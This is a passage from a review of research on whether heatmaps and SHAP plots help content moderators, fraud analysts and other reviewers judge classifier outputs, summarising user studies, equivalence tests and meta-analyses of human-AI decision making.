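A moderator lacks most of these advantages, because they have a single post and don't know whether the flag is a mistake. Suppose the heatmap shows "gay" in deep red. An auditor can add this to a pattern of similar cases that may lead the provider to fix the service. The moderator learns very little from it about whether the flag is correct, because a classifier that overreacts to the word "gay" will also flag many posts that really are hateful towards gay people. The moderator could discount a correct flag, or take the red as a sign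 that the word itself is the problem. Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators may defer to a service even when it flags too much, but they didn't test whether SHAP plots make this more or less likely.

Moderators could still benefit from the audit without seeing a heatmap. Their employer could tell them that the service tends to overreact to the word "gay" and that they should read posts containing it with extra care.

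### Training classifiers on human highlights

Researchers can also make heatmaps more plausible by training the classifier to produce plausible ones. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* uses HateXplain, a dataset of posts in which annotators marked the words that justified their label. Ordinary training penalises a classifier for wrong labels. This method adds a second penalty:

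$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-r_i)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $n$ is the number of words or word fragments in the post, $s_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r_i$ is 1 if the annotators marked the word and 0 if they didn't. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second penalty counts. If the annotators marked "parasites" and the classifier gives it an attribution of 0.2, that word adds $(0.2-1)^2=0.64$ to the sum. An attribution of 0.9 would add only 0.01.

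On HateXplain, training with attention weights raised the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms) from 0.82 to 0.84. It also lowered the false-positive rate on posts that mention identity groups, so the training can improve decisions as well as heatmaps. The highlighted words overlapped moderately with the annotators' marks, with an F1 of at most 0.60. Attention weights did best on plausibility, while Integrated Gradients did best on faithfulness, which the preprint measures by deleting the highlighted words and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. The preprint suggests that moderators may find LIME's whole-word highlights easier to read, but acknowledges that it did not test usability with people.

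Closer agreement with annotators could even make a heatmap less useful for catching mistakes. A heatmap that highlights something absurd, such as a place name, gives a moderator a reason to distrust the flag, and the added penalty discourages such heatmaps. This helps if the classifier stops relying on place names as a result. But if it mainly learns to produce attributions that annotators would approve of, the mistaken flags will continue and moderators will lose the warning.

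## LRP heatmaps and predicting what a classifier will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used forward prediction to test whether LRP heatmaps teach people how a classifier works. Participants who had seen heatmaps predicted its output correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who hadn't. The heatmaps probably helped, but not by much.

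### Why prediction measures understanding

A convincing picture can make people feel that they understand a classifier even when they don't, so asking them whether they understand it isn't enough. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter criterion, that people understand a classifier's rules if they can use them to predict its output. Someone who has worked out that a horse detector relies on legs, for example, should predict that it will miss a horse standing in tall grass.

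In a forward-prediction test, the right answer is whatever the classifier outputs, including its mistakes, so being good at recognising horses doesn't help on images the classifier gets wrong. People predict badly if the heatmap is unfaithful and suggests the wrong rule, or if it is faithful but nobody can read a rule from it. Forward prediction is therefore a good overall test of a display, although a bad result doesn't show which problem caused it.

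Colin and colleagues also argue that participants shouldn't see the explanation of the new input, because it may give away the answer. Suppose a tool coloured every flagged post red and every other post blue. People could then predict its flags perfectly without knowing the reasons for them.

### The experiment with cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues further trained VGG16, an image network, to detect 20 kinds of object in everyday photographs. They deliberately didn't make it as accurate as they could, to see whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths. They produced the heatmaps using the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$.

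The 64 participants all had technical backgrounds. One group of 16 saw only heatmaps, another saw only a bar chart of the network's ten highest scores for each example, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. With this two-by-two design, the researchers could use all 64 people to estimate both the effect of heatmaps and the effect of scores.

Every participant worked through the same 14 task images, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse". For each one, they saw 12 similar-looking examples with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses (the network didn't detect an animal that was there) and three false alarms (the network detected an animal that wasn't there). In the heatmap groups, the examples had heatmaps but the task image did not. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to, predicted whether it would detect the animal in the task image,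 and rated their confidence. They earned £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

### A gain of less than one image

With heatmaps, people correctly predicted the classifier's output for 60.7 percent of the 14 images, or about 8.5 images, compared with 55.1 percent, or about 7.7, without them. The difference is less than one image. The p-value was 0.045, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4.5 percent of the time if heatmaps had no effect. The bar charts of scores made no significant difference. Neither display changed people's confidence, which was typically "slightly confident".

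*Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports two earlier attempts that found no significant gain, which is some reason to discount the p-value. In the first, a pilot with 20 people, the averages were 67 percent with heatmaps and 65 percent without. The second, with 64 people, found no significant difference, and the heatmap group did slightly worse on images with middling scores. If heatmaps had no effect, at least one of three independent experiments would still produce a p-value below 0.05 about 14 percent of the time. But the design had improved by the third attempt. The examples now looked like the task image, and participants had to think about features before answering, so it's plausible that the heatmaps had become more useful.

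Accuracy depends heavily on which images the researchers chose. In the second experiment, people got 9.15 of 12 predictions right when the network's scores were high and 6.47 of 12 when they were middling. The published experiment used middling scores because pilot participants found high scores easy to predict and scores near the cut-off almost impossible. So 60.7 percent isn't an estimate of how well people can predict this network in general.

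The figure is still low. The network detected the animal in 10 of the 14 task images, correctly in six and mistakenly in four, so someone who predicted a detection every time would have scored 71 percent.

### Expecting the classifier to be right

Across all four groups, participants correctly predicted the network's output for 79.4 percent of its correct detections, 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of its misses. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3 percent of cases, but it was correct in 42.9 percent. Alqaraawi suggests that people answer an easier question, whether they themselves recognise a horse, instead of working out whether the network will.

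In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2 percent for false alarms and 43.8 percent for misses. These match the other figures exactly if they cover only the 32 people who saw heatmaps, and we can then calculate the results for everyone else by subtraction.

| Network's result | Images | Correct predictions without heatmaps | Correct predictions with heatmaps |
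|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 6 | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| False alarm | 4 | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| Miss | 4 | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| All | 14 | 55.1% | 60.7% |

On this reading, heatmaps improved predictions mostly for images in which the network missed the animal. People without heatmaps predicted a detection for 70 percent of these images and for 65 percent of those in which the network detected the animal, so they couldn't tell the two apart. With heatmaps, the figures were 56 and 68 percent. This is more encouraging for heatmaps than the overall score, but it rests on four misses, any of which could have been unusual. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design can't support conclusions about each kind of result separately, because they didn't fully balance the order of the tasks and included no images in which the network correctly detected nothing.

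### Noticing a feature without understanding the model

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people wrote. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the features participants named into those a heatmap could highlight, such as legs or ears, and general attributes, such as colour, background or image quality. The first kind made up 83.9 percent of the features named by people with heatmaps, compared with 54.6 percent for people without them. For horses, the heatmap groups mentioned legs, outline, tail and belly far more often.

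This shows that people used the heatmaps, but not that they named the right features, since nobody had an independent list of what the network relied on.

Noticing a feature that heatmaps highlight can help people predict what a classifier will do. In the second experiment in the thesis, heatmaps of horses tended to highlight the legs. One task image showed a horse whose legs weren't visible, and for that reason 12 people in the heatmap condition correctly predicted that the classifier would miss it. Four people without heatmaps wrongly predicted a detection because they could see the horse's face. But this is about the easiest case for a heatmap, because people could predict the result by checking for one body part.

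Heatmaps are much less useful when the answer depends on something missing from the image. When the network missed a horse, the heatmap usually highlighted very little, so people could see that the network had found little evidence of a horse but not what evidence it would have needed. Heatmaps also can't show general properties such as poor contrast, which may cause a miss but belongs to the whole image rather than to any group of pixels. The groups that saw heatmaps mentioned such properties less, so the heatmaps may have drawn attention away from them.

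Even a feature that the heatmap highlights may matter more or less in the next image. Alqaraawi and colleagues ask whether a score would fall by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 if a feature were absent. A heatmap of one image doesn't show the size of the drop, which may depend on which other features are present. The identical SHAP plots for classifiers A and B didn't show it either. Photographs are also difficult because the same kind of object may appear differently in the next image, such as a horse facing the other way.

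Colin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger study, with 1,150 crowd workers and six heatmap methods, though not LRP. One of their classifiers told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last of three sessions, people who had trained with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image, correctly predicted its output 84 percent of the time, against 63 percent for people who had trained without heatmaps. In another task, the classifier had misclassified half of the photographs used, which came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. None of the six methods improved people's predictions overall in that task. Heatmaps seem to help people predict a classifier that relies on one crude shortcut they can see, but to be much less useful when a fairly good classifier makes assorted mistakes.

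The heatmaps in these experiments may have been unfaithful, and more faithful ones might teach people more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated classifier of line graphs, so they knew exactly which part of each graph determined the output. Predictions got worse when the highlight covered only 70 percent of the right region. But even when the highlight was fully correct, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used, so accurate forward prediction doesn't guarantee understanding.

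### Heatmaps on the image itself

Learning how a network behaves from 12 examples is hard, perhaps too hard for any display to help much. Alqaraawi therefore ran an easier test with 144 people, using heatmaps of the same images they had to judge. They guessed the network's score by choosing one of five levels, from very low to very high. Without a heatmap, they were right 17 percent of the time, slightly below the 20 percent expected from chance. With one, they were right about 30 percent of the time.

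The 144 people were split among six displays, one of which was an edge detector that did not use the network at all. People improved with that display too. Since participants judged the same image with and without a heatmap, some of the improvement may have come from a second look. LRP did significantly better than the edge detector, but Alqaraawi suggests this is because LRP preserves the total score as it passes relevance back, so the strength and colour of its heatmaps partly reveal the score. Colin and colleagues warned about this kind of clue, which is of little use to a moderator who already has the score on the screen.

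Participants also had to say which part of the animal would lower the score most if it were covered. This is close to what *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls counterfactual simulation, predicting the output for an altered input after seeing the original. A heatmap should arguably help most with this question, because its colours are supposed to mark the parts that matter. Participants did no better with LRP than with the edge detector. The only display that beat the edge detector was one Alqaraawi made by covering each body part in turn and colouring it by the change in the score.

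### Three ways to rank heatmaps

Researchers could avoid such experiments if questionnaires or formulas gave the same answers. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by dividing 166 graduates in information and communication technology among Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. The study didn't include LRP. It also had no group without heatmaps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show whether any of them helped.

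Participants saw three images from a category, such as one breed of dog, with their heatmaps. They estimated how often the network classified images of that category correctly, and then predicted which of six more images it would get right. They did this for 12 categories and filled in questionnaires about trust and satisfaction. The researchers also computed seven mathematical measures of the heatmaps, including a deletion test like the one Risch and colleagues used.

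| Kind of measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and satisfaction | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on mathematical measures | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The three kinds of measure gave different results. People were about equally satisfied with every method and performed best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation won the most mathematical measures. Its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, which is a reason to be cautious about those measures.

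Grad-CAM's lead is small. Participants made fewer wrong predictions with it than with Guided Backpropagation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Grad-CAM's heatmaps may also have been easier to read because only they showed the original photograph clearly beneath the colours. Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37 to 40 percent as only slightly better than chance. That comparison assumes chance is 50 percent, and if the network classified most of the images correctly, people could have done better by always predicting that it would be right. Yet before the main task, 96 percent of participants agreed that they understood how to use heatmaps to evaluate a classifier.

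Kares and colleagues also tested whether better mathematical scores for heatmaps were associated with better estimates of the network's accuracy. Of 21 comparisons, 12 were statistically significant, but in seven of those, better scores were associated with worse estimates. For two of the methods, for example, estimates were better when heatmaps changed more in response to slight changes in the image, which counts as a defect. These associations are weak evidence in either direction because they are based on only 12 categories, some of which may have been easier to judge for unrelated reasons. Still, they give no support for using a few computed scores in place of a test with people.

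### What carries over to moderators of images

A moderator who reviews flagged images mostly sees correct flags and false alarms. Images that the classifier missed reach people only by other routes, such as user reports. The gain in the cat and horse experiment came mainly from images that the network missed. For the ten images in which the network detected an animal, correct predictions rose only from 65 to 68 percent.

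Moderators also have a different job, which is to judge the classifier's output rather than predict it. This would be trivial with everyday photographs, because anyone can see without a heatmap that a dog isn't a horse. Many contested images are hard to judge because people can recognise everything in them and still disagree about whether they break a rule. An experiment with cats and horses therefore can't show whether heatmaps make moderators' decisions better or worse, and even a forward-prediction test with moderators would have to measure their decisions separately.

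The participants' technical training probably made heatmaps easier for them to understand than they would be for most moderators. But they had at most 40 minutes with the network, while a moderator may work with the same classifier for months. With that much practice, moderators might learn to predict the classifier from heatmaps, or they might learn just as well from seeing its mistakes. The study also tested only VGG16, and newer classifiers may be easier or harder to predict.

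The tendency to expect correct output is more worrying, because a moderator who assumes the classifier detected what a person would see has less reason to question a flag. But the experiment measured only predictions, and people who expect a classifier to be right may still reject its output when they look at the image themselves.

The list of things a heatmap leaves out carries over best, because those gaps don't depend on who is looking. Suppose a classifier flags a photograph of a museum display that contains a Nazi flag, and the heatmap colours the flag red. A photograph of the same flag at a rally could produce much the same red patch. The moderator needs to know whether the classifier used the glass case and the printed label beside it. If those areas have no colour, the classifier may not have used them, or their effects may have cancelled out, and the heatmap doesn't show which.

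## SHAP plots for people who check automated alerts

Many people outside moderation also have to check whether a model's alert is right, such as an alert about a payment or a patient. Several research teams have tested SHAP plots on such tasks, first with students and then with professionals, and none has found a clear gain in the accuracy of people's decisions.

### Students checking income predictions

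*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants in total. In both, a classifier had made a positive prediction and the participant had to say whether it was correct. Weerts and colleagues thought a strange SHAP plot might warn people that the prediction was wrong, and a sensible one might draw their attention to something they had missed.

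In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates from an introductory machine-learning course checked predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The classifier was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It used five facts about each person from census data. Students saw those facts, the classifier's confidence score for that person, and its average confidence score. They judged ten predictions this way and judged each again with a SHAP plot added.

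Their accuracy was 0.59 without the plot and 0.61 with it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.35). The published test statistics, which cover 978 pairs of answers, are consistent with a gain of about 12 correct answers, or 1.2 percentage points, so the rounded averages slightly overstate the improvement. The statistics are also consistent with roughly one answer in seven changing once the plot appeared, about 74 from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong.

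In a separate round, students rated how much mental effort each prediction took, on a scale from 1 to 9. The averages were 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it. This comparison is weaker because the two conditions used different people's data, and the SHAP cases always came second. Weerts and colleagues also dropped two of the five SHAP cases because students had found them much easier than the others, which probably raised the SHAP average.

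### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant difference is often poor evidence that two conditions are the same. The usual test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the true difference is zero. With few participants, the data will hardly ever contradict it, even if the true difference is large.

Weerts and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For accuracy, theirs was 0.05, or five percentage points. If $\Delta$ is the true accuracy with SHAP minus the true accuracy without it, the test starts from

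$$H_0:\ \Delta\le -0.05\ \text{ or }\ \Delta\ge 0.05,$$

and tries to reject both halves. One test asks whether the data rule out a loss of five points or more, and another asks whether they rule out a gain of five points or more. Only if both succeed can the researcher conclude that the difference lies inside the margin. Here both did, with p-values below 0.001. The difference in mental effort also fell within its margin, which was half a point on the scale.

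A confidence interval shows the same thing in a more familiar form. The published statistics imply a 99 percent interval of about −2 to +4 points for the gain in accuracy, which is within the range of −5 to +5. With a tenth as many answers and the same averages, the interval would be about −8 to +11 points. The usual test would still have found no significant difference, but SHAP could have been very helpful or quite harmful.

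The conclusion depends on the five-point margin, which is a judgement about how large a difference matters. A platform that reviews 100,000 flags a day might care a lot about a gain of three points, or 3,000 more correct decisions daily. The test also treats all 978 pairs as independent, although each student contributed about ten and everyone judged the same ten people. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval reflects, especially about how SHAP would do with other cases.

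The set-up could also have hidden a benefit. Students had already given an answer before they saw the plot, which may have made them reluctant to change their answer (though a second look could have improved it without any plot). Each case also had only five facts, and people need little help to find the important ones among so few. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort only when a case had many features.

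### The second experiment

The second experiment dealt with these two problems. Participants checked predictions about whether pupils at two Portuguese schools would pass mathematics, and each case had 13 features, such as absences and previous failures. The 57 participants were mostly graduate and PhD students in computer science or data science who knew the basics of SHAP.

Weerts and colleagues used a crossover design. One group saw the cases in set A with SHAP plots and those in set B without them, and the other group saw the reverse. Every participant and every case was therefore included in both conditions, but nobody judged the same case twice. If set A were harder, this would affect the results with and without SHAP plots equally.

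Before the main experiment, Weerts and colleagues tested whether the plots would match people's intuitions. They asked 20 other students to look at pupils' data and mark whether each fact made a positive prediction more likely, less likely or neither. They then measured how well these judgements agreed with the SHAP values. This let them check whether SHAP helped more when its plots looked reasonable or when they looked odd.

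Weerts and colleagues found no significant effect of SHAP on accuracy or mental effort, and no sign that its effect depended on how intuitive the plot was. But these results are much less precise than those of the first experiment. The interval for SHAP's effect on accuracy runs from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. For someone who is right 60 percent of the time without SHAP, accuracy with it could be anywhere from 42 to 80 percent. In the pretest, most predictions were correct and had plots that agreed well with intuition, which left few unintuitive plots to learn from. They drew no conclusion about speed because the times didn't meet the assumptions of their statistical model.

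The evidence that SHAP makes little difference comes almost entirely from the first experiment. In the second, participants explained each answer in writing, and the plot seemed to affect their reasons in five of 14 cases. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people who saw the SHAP plot mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't see it. For another, 8 of 27 who saw the plot mentioned plans for higher education, compared with 1 of 17 who didn't.

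Weerts and colleagues conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to facts people would otherwise ignore. But in one of their five examples, people mentioned paid mathematics classes more often with the plot (4 of 16) than without it (1 of 28), even though the SHAP value was only −0.01 and the largest values in the data were around 0.1. This may be chance, since the groups were small, but it may also be that a plot draws attention to any feature it lists, even one that hardly affected the score.

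### Plausible plots and wrong alerts

After the first experiment, students discussed the cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how they had decided. They relied mostly on the person's data and then on the confidence score. They took a SHAP plot that looked intuitive as evidence that the prediction was correct, and mentally adjusted the score when the plot looked odd. One group thought a score was too low because a capital gain had pulled it down, which they found "quite counter-intuitive". In rare cases, a plot changed what students believed about the question itself. Because students wrote the reports afterwards, their reasoning may appear more orderly than it was.

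Both habits can lead to mistakes. When the invented classifier A wrongly flags the post about the landlord, its SHAP plot has long bars for "immigrants" and "parasites", the words one would expect. These bars are the score divided into parts, so a moderator who treats an intuitive plot as confirmation of the score counts the same evidence for removing the post twice.

A mistake is especially hard to catch with a plot when the classifier's reasons are plausible, because nothing in the plot looks wrong. Clinicians may react to such plots much as the students did. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior doctor said that after a plausible explanation "obviously I would have to rethink". Rethinking helps if the doctor has missed something, but a plausible explanation of a false alarm would also make the doctor rethink.

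Adjusting the score by hand is more reasonable, and it's the right response if the classifier has reacted to a misspelt place name. But SHAP values don't show how far to adjust. Suppose a moderator decides that merely mentioning immigrants shouldn't count against a post, and subtracts that word's 0.25 from classifier A's 0.90. That leaves 0.65, still above the threshold of 0.60. Yet classifier A gives only 0.50 when "immigrants" is missing, because part of the SHAP value for "parasites" depended on both words being there.

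People can also reject a correct alert because its plot looks odd. A moderator who doesn't know a new coded insult may see a long bar for an innocent-looking word and conclude that the classifier is wrong. Whether the plots help people overall depends on how often odd plots come with wrong alerts and plausible plots with correct ones. An average over all alerts can hide a gain on correct alerts and a loss on wrong ones, or the reverse.

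### Fraud analysts

Professionals know their cases far better than students do, so they might be better at telling a good reason from a plausible one. Fraud analysts do work much like that of moderators. Payments that a model classifies with high confidence are approved or rejected automatically, and analysts check many of the rest.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional analysts to check real payments to an online retailer for fraud. The retailer's model at the time had scored the payments. The analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, another 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 for each of three explanation methods, including SHAP. The display listed the six of the model's 111 features that contributed most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

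Analysts were right 62.0 percent of the time with the data alone, 51.0 percent with the score, and 59.7 percent with the score and SHAP. They took 60, 45 and 46 seconds per payment, respectively. The score made them faster but less accurate, and adding SHAP seems to have restored most of the lost accuracy while taking only about one second more per payment.

But the gain of nearly nine points over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had planned the last stage to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of nine. The order of the stages was also fixed, so practice or fatigue could have produced some of the differences. They had also selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. People who expect mostly honest customers will approve too many payments in such a sample, and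 approving everything would have been correct 50 percent of the time, almost as often as the analysts were with the score alone.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) then ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts, using payments new to each analyst (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 percent, used 500 payments per condition, and let analysts escalate suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also added two control displays, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds value of the transaction time.

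Accuracy is a poor measure when only 15 percent of payments are fraudulent, because approving everything would be 85 percent accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300 in lost goods, fees and further fraud. Declining an honest $100 order costs $80, because some customers will pay another way. If honest and fraudulent orders had the same average value, approving everything would lose about 13 percent. The analysts lost less than that in every condition except perhaps LIME. Their loss with LIME was 11.6 percent, close enough to 13 that the comparison depends more on the assumption of equal order values.

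| Display | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. SHAP slowed them down again by 16 seconds per payment (p = 0.01) and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. Random features did about as well as SHAP. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, so roughly six of the 16 extra seconds probably come from slightly more frequent escalation.

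The share of fraud caught was 11 points lower with SHAP, which would be worrying if the effect were real, but the difference wasn't significant. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so 11 points is about eight payments. As with the nine-point gain in the earlier experiment, the sample is too small to show whether SHAP caused the difference.

The comparison between SHAP and random features is less reliable than it looks because analysts saw SHAP before any other explanation and the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations, which would have made their decisions faster with the later displays. Even so, if SHAP had given analysts information they badly needed, they should have made better decisions with it than with a random list of features.

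The analysts could tell that something was wrong with the random and irrelevant features. They rated the quality of the information much lower than with SHAP, although the screen still showed the payment data and the score, and they felt less sure of their decisions. They rated the information as high quality for 64 percent of payments with SHAP and 54 percent with the score alone. The higher ratings for SHAP did not come with better decisions, so a company that relied on analysts' ratings would have chosen SHAP even though it was slower.

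In interviews, the analysts said that explanations had helped them see which parts of the data to look at. They also wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to their organisation's past decisions. A moderator could reasonably ask for the same, because a red highlight on "parasites" is more useful if the moderator can also see how colleagues have ruled on posts that quote the word.

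### A larger trial and what professionals think

Three analysts is a very small sample, and anything peculiar to them affects every condition. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from real payments and four public datasets about credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw the model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons, and decided whether the case was risky. For comparison, some cases had no explanation.

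The charts came in eight versions, which differed in how they defined the score when a feature is missing. One replaced the missing feature with zero, for example, and another with its average. The conditional version, which is close to Lundberg and Lee's original definition, used values that tend to occur with the known ones. The screen looked the same in each case, so any difference between versions had to come from the numbers.

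None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. For someone who would otherwise be right 80 percent of the time, that means being right 75 to 83 percent of the time. Each estimate is quite uncertain, and the interval for the best version runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that one of the versions helps, but it gives no good reason to expect that.

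Three versions made people more confident, and the conditional one multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Their abstract says that explanations consistently raised confidence, but two versions barely changed it. Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy also doesn't mean that people accepted more wrong scores. The added confidence would still matter in moderation if it led people to escalate fewer difficult posts, although the fraud analysts in the earlier experiment didn't escalate less with SHAP.

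Participants' mistakes were much more closely related to errors in the model's score than to the explanation. When the score was badly wrong, people were much less likely to be right, with or without a chart. This could be because they followed the score, or because the cases the model gets wrong are also hard for people, and probably both. Professional analysts were about as accurate as the other participants, after adjusting for the cases they saw. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues don't report whether the charts helped professionals more than others, which a platform would want to know.

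Many other recent studies of SHAP asked professionals for their opinions but didn't measure their decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. Agreement like this doesn't mean that diagnosis improved, as the fraud analysts' ratings show. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is more careful, stating that favourable ratings from its five clinicians aren't evidence of clinical benefit.

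Opinions are more useful for finding out what professionals dislike. *CHiRPE* (2026) is relevant to moderation because its model classifies text. Clinical experts rated bar plots and heatmaps of individual words below every display that grouped the SHAP values by symptom, and preferred a symptom plot with a written summary. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that process engineers consistently skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the final recommendation, and that the researchers removed the raw SHAP values from the display.

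People who look at the plots may still misread them. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their shifts after an hour of training, and those who viewed them more often were more satisfied. Nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly, and nurses who were already satisfied may have been more willing to look at them.

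### Pooled evidence

Combining many trials can reveal small effects that single trials miss. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

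People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Explanations made hardly any difference to either figure.

| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people or AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation (228 results) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| With explanation (142 results) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |

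The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The results with and without explanations mostly come from different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so this comparison is weaker than an experiment that randomly assigns some people to see a plot. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison would understate their benefit. The analysis also combines every kind of explanation, although the kind seems to matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on the same income data that Weerts and colleagues used. Showing people similar past cases improved their performance, while highlighting features left them performing worse than in the control condition.

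Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to whether people or the AI are better at the task. Combining the two beat either alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If that's right, a moderator's knowledge of the policy and the language may matter more for catching wrong flags than a SHAP plot does.

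An October 2026 update was more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and the advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This finding needs confirmation. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and looked at many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

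Even if the finding holds up, it probably has little bearing on SHAP. The update left out experiments with simple predictive models, so it would exclude the student and fraud experiments, which used random forests. A generative system's explanation is usually text, which can include a fact or an argument that the reader hadn't considered. The explanation can also be wrong, but the reader can often check it against the case. A SHAP plot, by contrast, gives a moderator no new facts about the post.

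## A SHAP dashboard tried by volunteer moderators

Other researchers have built dashboards for people who check posts for hate speech, and these dashboards include coloured words. Some researchers asked people what they thought of the dashboard. Others recorded whether people accepted the labels it suggested, which is closer to a moderator's job but doesn't show whether their decisions were right.

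### Moderators rate a dashboard

*AI-Assisted and Explainable Hate Speech Detection for Social Media Moderators* (Bunde, 2021) presents a dashboard that explains why a neural network predicted that a text contains hate. The results are all people's opinions about the dashboard. They considered it valuable, and the explanations made them rate it as more useful, easier to use and more trustworthy. The explanations also made them more willing to use it.

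In *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Meske and Bunde (2022) developed the idea over three design cycles. In each cycle they built or revised a screen, asked people about it, and used the answers to design the next version. The highlights came from the classifier's own interpretation software, not from SHAP or LRP.

For the first cycle, Meske and Bunde interviewed 11 people from a university environment who had moderated on social media for between six months and six and a half years. The screen coloured the words that mattered most to the classifier, ranked them in a bar chart, and showed the classifier's confidence on a dial. The interviewees liked it overall, but one saw no use for the bar chart when making a decision, and another found the colours too intrusive for long periods of work. A third wanted to know what moderators had done about the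 same author in the past. Meske and Bunde then dropped the bar chart and the dial, and added a history of penalties.

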